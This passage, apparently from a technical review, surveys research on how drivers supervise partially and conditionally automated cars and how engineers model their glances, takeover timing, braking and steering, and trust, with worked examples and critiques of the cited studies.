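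*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* cites several other real-world studies that also found longer glances away from the road, or less time spent looking at it, at Level 2, though one of them found no significant change in the average glance duration. The size of the effect probably depends on the car and the traffic. Morando, in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, found that glances varied with whether the automation was on, whether the driver was following another vehicle, and how light it was. A model that draws glances at random from a single distribution would miss this variation and have the driver look away as readily in dense traffic as on an empty road.

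Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, followed 16 experienced Tesla owners and found that glances down and hands-free driving increased immediately after they switched Autopilot on. A model of an experienced user should therefore change its behaviour as soon as the mode changes, without a delay for boredom to set in, but new users behave differently.

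### How drivers change over weeks

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month. The car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. It first showed a silent message and a flashing blue light, then added tones, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers received 3,858 reminders over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot.

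The drivers learned how long they could ignore the car before it made a noise. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders that ended at the silent stage rose from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that went further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. In the seconds around a silent reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the display was 9 points higher. The drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

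An engineer who counted only the louder alerts would conclude that the safeguard was working better each week, while counting only the silent ones would suggest the opposite. Mueller and colleagues think the same learning caused both changes. A model in which drivers respond to every reminder with a fixed probability could therefore match the first week or the fourth, but not the change between them.

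While a silent reminder was showing, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, because they were looking at the display. A simulation should include this side effect of the warning.

Drivers also differed greatly. Four of the 14 were locked out at some point, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. A model of the average driver would not represent someone like this, but a sample of 14 is too small to show how common such drivers are. The researchers analysed behaviour only around the reminders, not over whole trips. The cars detected hands by the force on the wheel, and drivers may learn different habits in newer cars that track their eyes with a camera.

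In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) tested whether an earlier finding of growing distraction would hold up, using the same method. The 29 participants, in three groups, each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The first group's data mostly came from the earlier study. Pilot Assist is Volvo's Level 2 system. The table shows how much of the time drivers were doing something else with their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating.

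| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B began cautiously and were less distracted with the automation than without it, but two weeks later they were more distracted with it. Group C was highly distracted with Pilot Assist from the start. That group had newer software and used the system far more, and its training had stressed the automation's benefits, while the other groups' training had stressed its limits. We cannot tell from the study which of these made the difference.

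Group B's 24.7% in the last column comes from about 36 minutes of driving, so one person eating lunch could change the result. The pattern agrees with the Tesla study, and a model should allow for drivers becoming less careful with experience, but these numbers are too uncertain to set how fast that happens.

### What makes a takeover faster or better

Takeover time is the most studied quantity in this field, and most of the measurements come from Level 3. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on Level 3 takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate use of the brake or steering wheel. It draws on an earlier analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 cases from the literature. In those cases, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for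 individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Within a single experiment the times are skewed as well, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. In the stationary-vehicle example, the driver had 3.1 seconds to start braking. A model that gave every driver the average of 2.72 seconds would predict no crashes, but real drivers who took longer than 3.1 seconds would hit the vehicle. McDonald and colleagues noted in 2019 that most studies report only averages, which makes the slow drivers hard to model.

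When the car gives drivers more warning, they take longer to respond but generally take over better. Very long warnings bring little further benefit, and drivers may take them for false alarms. Takeover time is therefore partly the driver's choice, so an engineer who measures it with a 7-second warning and applies it to an emergency with 3 seconds left will make drivers look too slow. Shortening the time without also making the modelled steering and braking worse would overstate how well drivers take over.

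Drivers take over more slowly and less well in heavy traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which the review tabulates, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, put 57 people in a Level 3 simulator at 100 km/h and gave them 7 seconds to avoid a collision scene ahead. In denser traffic, they came closer to a collision and braked and steered harder.

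**Secondary task.** What the driver was doing beforehand also affects the response, though less consistently. In Körber's experiment, a phone conversation delayed young drivers by 0.1 to 0.4 seconds but had no consistent effect on older ones. In the 2025 experiment, participants did a memory task of varying difficulty until the request came. The task affected how close they came to a collision, but not how hard they braked or steered. A model that represents distraction only as a longer delay would miss cases where the driver responds promptly but chooses badly.

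Drivers take over slightly faster when a warning combines signals. In a study by Yoon and colleagues, also in the review, drivers who were watching a video took over in 2.42 seconds on average after a visual alert alone, and in 1.88 seconds when the seat or wheel also vibrated. Individual drivers typically differed from these averages by about a second, so takeover times varied more between drivers than between warnings.

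**Repeated exposure.** Practice changed takeover times in the studies McDonald and colleagues reviewed, but repetition made little difference to most measures in the Leeds experiment. Hazards appeared about once a minute in that experiment, so participants probably expected trouble from the start. The 2025 experiment had the same weakness. Each person faced nine takeovers, all within a minute of switching the automation on, whereas a real driver may go months without one.

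How much of this applies to Level 2 depends on whether the car asks the driver to take over. If it does, as when the lane markings fade, the driver has to notice the request and respond much as at Level 3. Traffic and the type of warning should then have effects in the same direction as at Level 3, but response times may be shorter, since a supervising driver ought to be watching already.

In a silent failure, the car issues no takeover request, so the time available to the driver starts when the hazard comes into view. Much of that time may pass before the driver realises that the car will not react. Level 3 takeover times do not include this delay, because the driver learns from the request that the car needs help. Adding a fixed amount to them would not work, since on the test track the delay ranged from almost nothing to longer than the time available.

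### The behaviours a model needs

The ratings in the table are judgements about Level 2 and reflect the number of drivers, how realistic the setting was and whether separate studies agree.

| What the model has to reproduce | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers take over for routine reasons as well as in emergencies | Wang and Zhou: 16,446 takeovers on real roads, Level 2 | Strong, though openpilot users may not be typical |
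| The danger often keeps growing for a second or so after the takeover, and drivers brake harder when it is more urgent | Wang and Zhou: 6,206 takeovers on real roads, Level 2 | Strong for following another vehicle |
| Some drivers watch an obstacle and act too late or not at all, because they expect the car to act | Victor and colleagues and Pipkorn and colleagues: 76 drivers on a test track, Level 2 | Strong that it happens; weak on how often |
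| Supervising drivers see hazards as early as manual drivers but act later | Lee and colleagues: 48 drivers in a simulator, Level 2 | Moderate |
| Long glances away from the road become much more common | Morando and colleagues: 290 Autopilot disengagements on real roads, Level 2 | Strong on direction; moderate on size |
| Drivers learn how long they can ignore reminders | Mueller and colleagues: 14 drivers over a month, Level 2 | Moderate for similar reminders; unknown for camera-based ones |
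| New users become more distracted as they gain experience | Reagan and colleagues: 29 drivers over four weeks, Level 2 | Moderate on direction; weak on speed and size |
| Response times vary widely, with a few very slow drivers, and depend on traffic, task and warning | Liang and colleagues: review of 100 articles, Level 3 | Moderate for requested takeovers; weak for silent failures |

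## How do models decide when and how a driver intervenes?

In the simplest model of an intervening driver, the computer draws a response time at random when a hazard appears. The draw commonly comes from a lognormal distribution, in which most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. Once that time has passed, the simulated driver brakes at a fixed rate until the car stops or hits something.

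In the example of the stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, the driver has 3.1 seconds to start braking at 8 m/s². Suppose response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the logarithm. About 3% of drivers then brake too late. The model needs only measured response times, and it includes the slow drivers that an average leaves out.

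### Why one distribution is not enough

A distribution of response times measured in one situation can be badly wrong in another. In *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues compared five earlier simulator experiments in which the vehicle ahead braked without warning. They used only each driver's first such event, when it was still a surprise. Drivers took an average of 1.04 seconds to brake in an experiment where the vehicle ahead was close and much slower, and 3.32 seconds in one where it was five seconds ahead. The experiments also differed in their vehicles and participants, so urgency may not explain the whole difference.

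Engineers can let the average takeover time vary with the situation. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes a formula that Gold and colleagues fitted to 753 takeovers in simulators. It predicts takeover time from the time available, traffic density, the lane, the driver's age and how many takeovers the driver has already had. Deng and colleagues instead simulated the driver's mental processing step by step, and their predictions for six experiments had a typical error of 0.5 seconds.

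Such models suit requested takeovers, where the designer knows how much time the request allows. But they fix the response time at the start. If the vehicle ahead begins to brake harder a second later, a real driver responds sooner, but the simulated driver keeps waiting. A model of silent failures therefore has to base the response on what the driver sees as the situation develops.

### Looming

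Drivers can get a good estimate of time to collision from the size of the other vehicle's image on the eye and how fast it grows. A vehicle 1.8 metres wide and 150 metres away covers an angle of 0.012 radians, or 0.7 degrees. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, this angle grows by 0.0024 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives a time to collision of 5 seconds. Researchers call this ratio tau, and a driver can perceive it without knowing the vehicle's size, distance or speed.

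Most braking models use the inverse of tau because it increases with danger, from 0.2 per second when 5 seconds remain before a collision to 1 per second when 1 second remains.

The simulated driver could respond once looming passes a threshold. In a model by Seppelt and Lee, which Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used for comparison, the driver brakes 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to 4 seconds. In the stationary-vehicle example, the driver brakes after 2.5 seconds and stops 19 metres short. However, the model gives only one average response for each situation, so it again leaves out drivers who respond slowly.

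### Evidence accumulation

In an evidence accumulation model, signals add up over time until the total reaches a threshold and triggers a response. Strong looming triggers it quickly, and weak looming can also trigger it if it lasts long enough. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used a rule that the computer applies again at every small time step:

new total = old total + (*k* × looming − *m*) × length of the step + noise

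The simulated driver brakes when the total reaches 1. The table explains the parts, including a delay that many models add to the rule.

| Part | What it represents | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The looming the driver sees | More looming brings it forward |
| Weight (*k*) | How strongly the driver reacts to looming | A higher weight brings it forward |
| Other evidence (*m*) | Everything else that counts for or against braking | A positive value delays it, a negative one brings it forward |
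| Noise | Random variation from moment to moment | Response times differ between otherwise identical runs |
| Threshold | How much evidence the driver needs | A higher threshold delays it |
| Non-decision time | Time to register the signal and move the foot | Adds a delay outside the decision |

A model can have several inputs, each with its own weight. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications on road users. Two of them add brake lights to looming, and one of those two found that the brake lights made no measurable contribution.

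Nearly all of this work is about manual driving. It is a reasonable starting point for automation because McDonald and colleagues concluded in their 2019 review that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving, though they respond later.

### The stationary vehicle again

Suppose the weight is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and there is no noise or other evidence. At constant speed, the time to collision after *t* seconds is 5 − *t*. The driver's total is the integral of 1/(5 − *t*) over time, or ln(5/(5 − *t*)). It reaches 0.5 when the time to collision has fallen to 5/e^0.5, or 3.03 seconds, so an attentive driver responds after 1.97 seconds.

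A driver who looks up after 2 seconds has 3 seconds left. With 3 in place of 5, the same calculation gives a response 1.18 seconds after the driver looks up. Another driver watches the road throughout but expects the car to brake, so discounts half the signal. This driver needs twice as much looming to reach the threshold and responds after 3.16 seconds.

| Driver | Braking starts | Distance left | Result with braking at 8 m/s² |
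|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the road | After 1.97 s | 91 m | Stops 35 m short |
| Looks up after 2 s | After 3.18 s | 55 m | Hits at about 5 m/s |
| Watches the road, but expects the car to brake | After 3.16 s | 55 m | Hits at about 4 m/s |

With a fixed response time of 1.5 seconds, the driver who looks away for 2 seconds hits the vehicle at 13 m/s. The crash is milder in the accumulation model, because the vehicle is closer and looming faster when this driver looks up, so the driver responds sooner. The attentive driver responds later than 1.5 seconds in this model, because there is little looming to respond to at first.

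With these settings, the response time is always 39% of the time to collision when the driver starts watching. The same driver with 10 seconds left would respond after 3.9 seconds. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* that takeover times in published experiments also rise roughly in proportion to the time available. Of the types of driver model they reviewed, they judged that only evidence accumulation could reproduce this.

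Both late drivers miss the deadline of 3.125 seconds by less than a tenth of a second. They would meet it with a slightly higher weight, so a single run without noise is weak evidence about safety. With noise, the engineer runs the same approach thousands of times and reports the share of runs that end in a crash.

Stationary vehicles are also difficult for this kind of model. In an early study by Markkula, which Bontje and colleagues include, accumulated looming reproduced how drivers braked behind slowing vehicles, but the simulated drivers braked too early behind stationary ones. A weight fitted to braking traffic may therefore not hold for a broken-down car.

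### Looming that the driver expected

The driver who discounted half of the looming illustrates predictive processing, the idea from neuroscience that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and responds mainly to errors in its predictions. Someone supervising adaptive cruise control expects to get closer to a braking vehicle before their own car slows down, so only looming beyond the expected amount is evidence that something is wrong. The input to the update rule is therefore the actual looming minus the predicted looming.

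Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested this idea in a simulator with 49 drivers, at Level 1. The drivers followed a van at 100 km/h, first with ordinary cruise control, which doesn't brake for traffic, and then with adaptive cruise control, which does. The van braked six times in each drive. In the second drive, the adaptive system twice failed to respond and gave no warning.

Drivers braked later when the adaptive system failed than with ordinary cruise control, and the researchers compared two explanations for the delay. One was that drivers were waiting for the system to brake, as they expected it to. The other was that supervising the system had made drivers less alert, which the researchers represented as a lower weight on looming.

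With the weight of 4.8 fitted to the ordinary cruise control drive, the prediction model matched the average response to the failures well without further fitting. The low-alertness model needed a new weight of 1.6, but it matched the wide spread of response times more closely and scored notably better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. It also predicted a markedly shorter delay when the van braked harder. The data showed a trend in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.

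In a questionnaire, 27 of the 49 drivers said they first noticed the failure because the car did not brake as they had expected. This favours the prediction model, though a driver could have such expectations and also be drowsy. Everyone drove with the adaptive system second, so tiredness may have contributed to the delay. In the prediction model, every driver knows exactly how the system brakes, but real drivers' expectations vary, which may be why the model produced too little variation.

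Wang and Zhou found a link between takeovers at Level 2 and looming above the human level. This is consistent with predictive processing but supports it only weakly, because the link barely improved their predictions.

A simulated driver that accumulates looming always responds before the crash, because the inverse of time to collision grows without limit as the gap closes. On the test track, however, some drivers watched the obstacle all the way and never acted. The model can come close to this only if the driver discounts nearly all of the looming. In the worked case, a driver who discounts 90% responds 0.03 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the crash. How much a driver expects of the car depends on trust and understanding, which the model does not explain.

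### A test on silent failures at Level 2

In a study for Safe-D, a road-safety research centre run by American universities, McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues put 64 people in a simulated Level 2 car travelling at 65 mph, one second behind the vehicle ahead. That vehicle either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car 5 or 10 seconds away. Half of the participants received an alert, while for the other half the automation failed without warning.

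Urgency strongly affected how soon people took over. Median takeover times were longer after silent failures than after failures with an alert, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers call these results a best case because they had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused.

They then fitted an evidence accumulation model to the braking times by trying many parameter combinations and keeping the one whose simulated times best matched the observed ones. The best weight was 7.7. They also fitted a lognormal distribution for comparison. On a measure of the distance between distributions, where zero is a perfect match, the accumulation model scored 0.06 and the lognormal 0.15.

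This is only moderate evidence for accumulation over a plain distribution of response times. The researchers fitted the accumulation model to the same data they used to score it, and the model has one more free parameter than a lognormal distribution. They had also excluded the 11 drives that ended in a crash, the ones a safety engineer most wants to predict.

The fitted weights also differ between experiments, so an engineer cannot confidently reuse a weight from one experiment in another. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues obtained a weight of 2.7 from the five earlier experiments, but their model then predicted slower responses than those of their own participants. Refitting the model gave 4.8, and the Safe-D study gave 7.7. Part of the difference may come from how much trouble the participants were expecting.

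Accumulation models usually describe the timing of responses better than fixed delays or thresholds do, according to a review by Bontje and colleagues that leaves out takeovers. Durrani and Lee found that this held even for responses they had left out of the fitting. Xue and colleagues found that accumulation did better than looming thresholds but worse than a statistical regression fitted to all the data. Most of the 28 publications reviewed did not test their models on new data, and at least one of the reviewers co-wrote 23 of the 28.

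### Taking over when nothing is wrong

Looming cannot explain why a driver takes over from a car that is in no danger. The model in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* covers some of these cases by accumulating distrust. Its input is the difference between how the car is driving and how the same person would drive. At every tenth of a second, the rule is:

new distrust = old distrust + *d* × (*w*₁ × spacing difference + *w*₂ × speed difference + *w*₃ × lateness) + noise

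The spacing and speed differences compare how the car follows traffic with how the driver would. Lateness is how far the trip is running behind its target time. The model scales each input to a common range, and the three weights add up to 1. The rate *d* determines how fast distrust grows, and the driver takes over when distrust passes a personal threshold. A driver who distrusts automation from the outset can start with a higher total.

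The researchers fitted the model by approximate Bayesian computation. The computer draws a set of parameters from a wide range, simulates the drive, and keeps the set if the simulated takeover is close to the real one. After many rounds, the kept sets show which values are plausible. This method does not require a formula for the probability of each takeover, which would be difficult to write for a model that depends on a whole drive.

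Participants took over in 34 of 48 drives with automation. Their role was probably closer to Level 3. The researchers excluded four takeovers with lane changes and one at the very start, which left 29. Many of the takeovers came 30 to 50 seconds in, while traffic was speeding up again after a slowdown.

The fitted values are hard to interpret as traits of the drivers. A fast build-up with a high threshold produces much the same takeover time as a slow build-up with a low threshold, and the fitted build-up speed and threshold did rise together. After fitting, the plausible values for initial distrust still covered almost the whole range the researchers had started from, so the data added little information about it.

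Even so, unlike a looming model, the model can predict that people will take over when the automation's driving style is harmless but irritating. An engineer could use it to compare two settings of a speed controller. Neither kind of model explains takeovers to leave the motorway, because simulating those requires giving the driver a destination.

### Getting hands and feet ready

McDonald and colleagues describe three kinds of preparation that can happen at the same time before a driver intervenes: moving the hands and feet to the controls, looking back at the road, and deciding what to do. The driver can't act until the slowest of these is finished. For example, a driver who is eating may decide what to do before finding somewhere to put the food.

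How soon a driver brakes depends heavily on whether preparation and decision overlap. Suppose the attentive driver in the worked case needs 1.97 seconds to decide and 1.2 seconds to bring a foot back from under the seat. Braking begins after 1.97 seconds if the foot starts moving at once, but after 3.17 seconds, which is too late, if it starts moving only after the decision. A Level 3 takeover request prompts the driver to get ready immediately. A silent failure gives no such prompt, so modellers should not assume that the driver prepares while still deciding.

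Even a driver who is ready needs time to change pedals, which Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) set at 0.2 seconds in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. In one of their simulations of manual driving, the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, 0.6 to accumulate enough evidence and 0.2 to move the foot, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. Adding the same 0.2 seconds in the worked case raises the impact speed of both late drivers to about 11 m/s.

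### Brake or steer?

Many models only allow the driver to brake, but real drivers sometimes steer around the obstacle. To find out what determines whether drivers steer, McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues analysed 286 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from the SHRP2 recordings of everyday manual driving. In 249 the driver only braked, and in the other 37 the driver braked and then steered.

The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict which of the two the driver did. The most useful predictors were the time to collision when the driver reacted and when the danger first became visible, followed by whether the driver had room to steer. In the tree they examined in detail, drivers without an escape route only braked. With less than about 4 seconds to collision, drivers tended to brake without steering even when they had room.

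The forest was right in 96% of test cases, but this figure is probably too high. There were few steering events, so the researchers duplicated some of them. They set aside 30% of the data for testing. That would be 86 of the 286 real events, but the published percentages fit a test set of about 145 cases, so the test set probably contained copies of events the forest was trained on. Always guessing "brakes only" would have been right for 87% of the real events.

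Accumulation models can represent a driver's choice between actions by keeping a separate total of evidence for each. Markkula and colleagues built such a model for takeovers from partial automation, where the actions were braking and changing lanes. Another approach uses a single total, with a threshold for braking at one end and a threshold for steering at the other. Bontje and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues in which a model of this type reproduced the timing of drivers' steering after the vehicle ahead braked, but not after another vehicle cut in.

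The model by Schumann and colleagues steers more often when the gap is short, because it penalises hard braking. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this prediction. It seems to conflict with the behaviour of the SHRP2 drivers, who tended to brake without steering when time was short, though the two studies measured urgency differently. Drivers may also choose differently between steering and braking at Level 2. On the test track with the rubbish bag and the inflatable car, researchers timed drivers' responses by their steering, and none of the drivers who crashed had braked. A simulated supervisor that can only brake would behave very differently from those drivers.

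### Control after the first action

So far, the simulated driver has braked at full strength from the first instant, but real drivers press the pedal progressively. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues modelled this as a steady increase in deceleration up to a maximum. In the urgent scenarios of their simulator study, the best fit was an increase of 4.25 m/s² every second, up to 7.4 m/s².

In the worked case, a car braking this way from 30 m/s needs 86 metres to stop, compared with 56 metres for immediate braking at 8 m/s². The attentive driver now stops only 5 metres short of the vehicle. The two late drivers hit it at 21 to 22 m/s, more than four times as fast as before, although their response times are the same. Assuming perfect braking can therefore make the predicted crash severity badly wrong, even when the driver's decision is modelled in detail.

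This pattern of braking explained 90% of the variation in a typical urgent takeover but only 50% in a less urgent one, where drivers often braked several times. With more time, drivers brake a little, see what happens and adjust, so the model has to allow for repeated responses.

Steering has a similar division between the first swerve and the steadying that follows. The swerve is open-loop control, because it is too quick for the driver to use feedback to correct it. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues modelled it as a single pulse, in which the wheel turns faster and then slower, and made the pulse larger when there had been more looming. The driver then steadies the car through closed-loop control, watching one nearby point on the road and another further ahead, and turning the wheel according to how the angles to these points change.

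On drives kept out of the fitting, the two-part model's pulse had roughly half the error of a model that used feedback throughout when predicting the swerve. The two models did about equally well at predicting how drivers steadied the car, but each explained only about a third of the variation. Anyone simulating whether the car drifts into the next lane after the swerve should therefore treat these results with caution.

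### Modelling the whole response

Separate models for timing, choice and control can conflict when combined. Two recent approaches use a single model to produce the driver's whole response.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, start from bounded rationality, the idea that people pursue sensible goals with limited information, time and mental capacity. They trained a simulated driver by trial and error, rewarding it for making progress and penalising it for crashing or leaving the road. They then gave it three human limits. It misjudges distances, more so for vehicles far away. It treats fast-approaching objects as especially threatening. Its actions take effect only after a delay of up to two seconds.

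The strength of these limits varies between drivers and from moment to moment, so the model estimates it during the drive. It simulates the last half-second with 20 different settings, gives more weight to those that match what the driver did, and uses the result to predict the next three seconds.

To test it, 41 people aged 20 to 35 each made 32 takeovers in a simulator. The car requested every takeover, 4 to 10 seconds before a work zone, and before most of them the driver was watching a video, playing a game or reading. This makes the experiment closer to Level 3 than to partial automation.

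The researchers then selected 200 takeovers that had ended in a collision, and checked how often each method predicted the collision in advance.

| Method | At least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with human limits, adjusted to the driver | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Same type of model without human limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Assuming constant speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

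The advantage is large, especially at 2 seconds, but every case in this test was a collision. A method that always predicted a crash would have scored 100%. The researchers would also have to run the model on the takeovers that ended safely to find out how often it raises false alarms. The comparison also does not show how much of the gain comes from the human limits and how much from adjusting them to each driver.

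Sun and colleagues also checked the estimated limits against eye-tracking data. When estimated perception was unusually poor, the driver's gaze was usually abnormal at about the same time. But their rule for one of the gaze measures labelled about 35% of all moments abnormal, and they counted any overlap as a match, so chance could explain many of the matches.

The model's main strength is predicting what a particular driver is about to do, which a car could use to help that person. A simulation run before the car exists has no real driver to observe, so an engineer would have to draw the limits from the values estimated for the 41 participants. The published test does not show how well that works.

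The other approach is active inference, which extends predictive processing from perception to action. In the model by Schumann and colleagues, the simulated driver predicts how the next few seconds may unfold and prefers futures without collisions, hard braking or leaving the lane. The driver keeps to the current plan as long as events match these preferences. When they do not, surprise accumulates, and once it reaches a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan. This process determines when the driver responds, whether the driver brakes or steers, and how hard the driver brakes.

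The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency in manual driving. In one, an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane at one of three angles. At the middle angle, most participants crashed, apparently because they could not tell where the car was going. The model crashed in 82% of runs at this angle and avoided a collision in nearly all runs at the other two. A simple response-time model could not explain the difference in crashes between angles, because participants had the same amount of time at each one. The model was less accurate on steering times, which varied between angles for humans but not in the simulation.

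Schumann and colleagues then ran the model, without readjusting it, on an emergency at an intersection. Bontje and colleagues, who reviewed a later version of the work, report that the model largely matched the human data there too. They also report that when the model did not accumulate surprise, the simulated driver responded much faster than people do.

The model has so far been applied only to people driving for themselves. Wei and colleagues (2022) applied active inference to automation failures, in a paper that Safe-D's *Enhancing automated vehicle safety through testing with realistic driver models* lists among the project's products. Schumann and colleagues, however, count the earlier work on automation failures among the models that reproduce only some aspects of the driver's response, such as its timing. To simulate a silent failure from the first sign of trouble to the end of the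 swerve, an engineer would have to add a supervising driver's expectations of the car to the fuller model and refit it to Level 2 drivers.

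## How do models represent attention, understanding and trust?

An accumulation model requires inputs for when the driver is looking at the road and how much of the looming the driver expects the car to deal with. The stationary-vehicle example used assumed values for both. To simulate thousands of drives, an engineer needs models that generate these values.

### Where the driver looks

The easiest way to simulate gaze is to reuse recordings of real drivers' glances. Whenever the simulated driver looks away, the computer picks one of the recorded durations at random. This reproduces the long glances that matter most for safety and requires no theory of why drivers look away. But the recordings come from particular cars, roads and phones, so they cannot show how glances would change if an engineer moved a button or changed the timing of a reminder.

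A switching model instead divides the driver's surroundings into a few targets, such as the road, the dashboard and a phone. At each time step, it gives the probability that the driver's gaze moves from one target to another. If a driver looking at a phone has a 60% chance of still looking at it half a second later, 13% of glances at the phone last at least 2 seconds (0.6⁴). If the chance is 70%, 24% of them last that long.

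These probabilities should depend on whether the person or the automation is driving. In a simulator, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) measured gaze shifts during manual driving, automated driving and the transitions between them. Drivers checked the speedometer less often during automated driving, and shifted their gaze more during the transitions, particularly to the surroundings and a tablet. A switching model with one set of probabilities for the whole journey would not capture these differences. In the simplest switching model, the probability of looking back also doesn't depend on how long the driver has been looking away, so a driver who has looked away for 3 seconds is no more likely to look back than one who has just looked down.

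Other models represent the driver's reasons for looking somewhere. The well-known SEEV formula scores each target by how much it stands out, how often the driver expects new information there and how valuable that information is, then subtracts the effort of looking. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) describes a simulated driver that learns when to look. One part of the model learns to steer and control speed, another learns to find items on a touchscreen, and a third learns to switch the eyes between the two tasks. The model learns by trial and error, with penalties for leaving the road and rewards for finishing the search.

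While looking at the screen, the simulated driver has to guess the car's position, and the guess gets worse. Slightly simplified, the rule for the uncertainty *u* is:

- eyes off the road: new *u*² = old *u*² + *n*²
- eyes on the road: new *u*² = (*a* × old *u*)² + (*b* × *e*)²

Here *n* is the noise that each step adds and *e* is the error in what the driver sees. The weights *a* and *b* add up to 1, and the driver relies more on eyesight when *e* is small compared with *n*. The table shows the rule applied in half-second steps with illustrative values of 0.2 metres for *n* and 0.1 metres for *e*, so *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8.

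| Time | Eyes on | Uncertainty about position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Road | 0.10 m |
| 0.5 s | Screen | 0.22 m |
| 1.0 s | Screen | 0.30 m |
| 1.5 s | Screen | 0.36 m |
| 2.0 s | Screen | 0.41 m |
| 2.5 s | Screen | 0.46 m |
| 3.0 s | Road | 0.12 m |
| 3.5 s | Road | 0.08 m |

A driver who tolerates an uncertainty of 0.35 metres would look up after 1.5 seconds, and one who tolerates 0.45 metres after 2.5 seconds. The actual model replaces the fixed limit with an estimate of how well the driving is likely to go, which drops as uncertainty grows. It drops faster at high speed and more slowly when lane centring is on, because the car is then less likely to leave the lane. The simulated driver therefore looks away for longer with the assistance on, which Jokinen and colleagues interpret as trust in automation.

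The model's parameters came from a simulator experiment, and its predictions were then compared with 27,676 touchscreen sequences from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. The drivers were either driving manually or using lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which together amount to Level 2. Without refitting, the model reproduced the drivers' shorter glances at higher speeds and longer glances with the assistance on. It explained 97% of the variation, but apparently across only six averages (three speed ranges, with and without assistance). The typical error was 1.7, presumably in seconds, compared with 0.11 in the simulator experiment. An error of 1.7 seconds would be large for a glance, so the model is more convincing on the direction of these effects than on their size.

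The simulated road also has no other traffic, so the model can't show whether a driver would look away while closing on a lorry. The simulated driver practises until it has learned how well the lane centring works, so its trust roughly matches the system's actual performance. The drivers who hit the obstacle on the test track trusted the car too much, and a model of them needs to be able to overestimate what the car can do.

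### From seeing to understanding

Cognitive architectures are computer models of the mental steps between seeing something and acting on it. COSMODRIVE, the virtual driver that failed to notice a braking lorry while looking at the radio, has separate modules for perception, cognition and action.

The perception module moves the virtual eye, which turns to things that stand out and to things the driver is looking for. LESCOT, the French laboratory behind the model, used eye-tracking data from real drivers to design these movements. The cognition module matches what the eye has seen with stored knowledge of traffic situations to form a mental representation, a picture of the road that includes how the situation will probably develop. Since this picture depends on what the driver has looked at and already knows, it can differ from the real road.

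The simulated driver makes a decision by imagining how this picture would change under different actions. In Bellet and colleagues' example, a driver behind a braking lorry might imagine changing lanes immediately, then imagine braking first and changing lanes afterwards, and choose the less risky option. The action module then operates the controls. Bellet and colleagues report no results comparing the model with real drivers, so it is unclear whether the model's picture goes out of date as quickly as a real driver's would.

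Researchers have tested takeover models based on ACT-R, a general architecture from psychology, more thoroughly. ACT-R represents knowledge as facts in memory and if-then rules, such as "if the lane ahead is blocked and the right lane is free, decide to move right". Every step takes time. *Towards a Cognitive Model of the Takeover in Highly Automated Driving* (Scharfe and Russwinkel, 2019) uses ACT-R to model the order in which drivers rebuild situation awareness, their understanding of what is around them and what will happen next.

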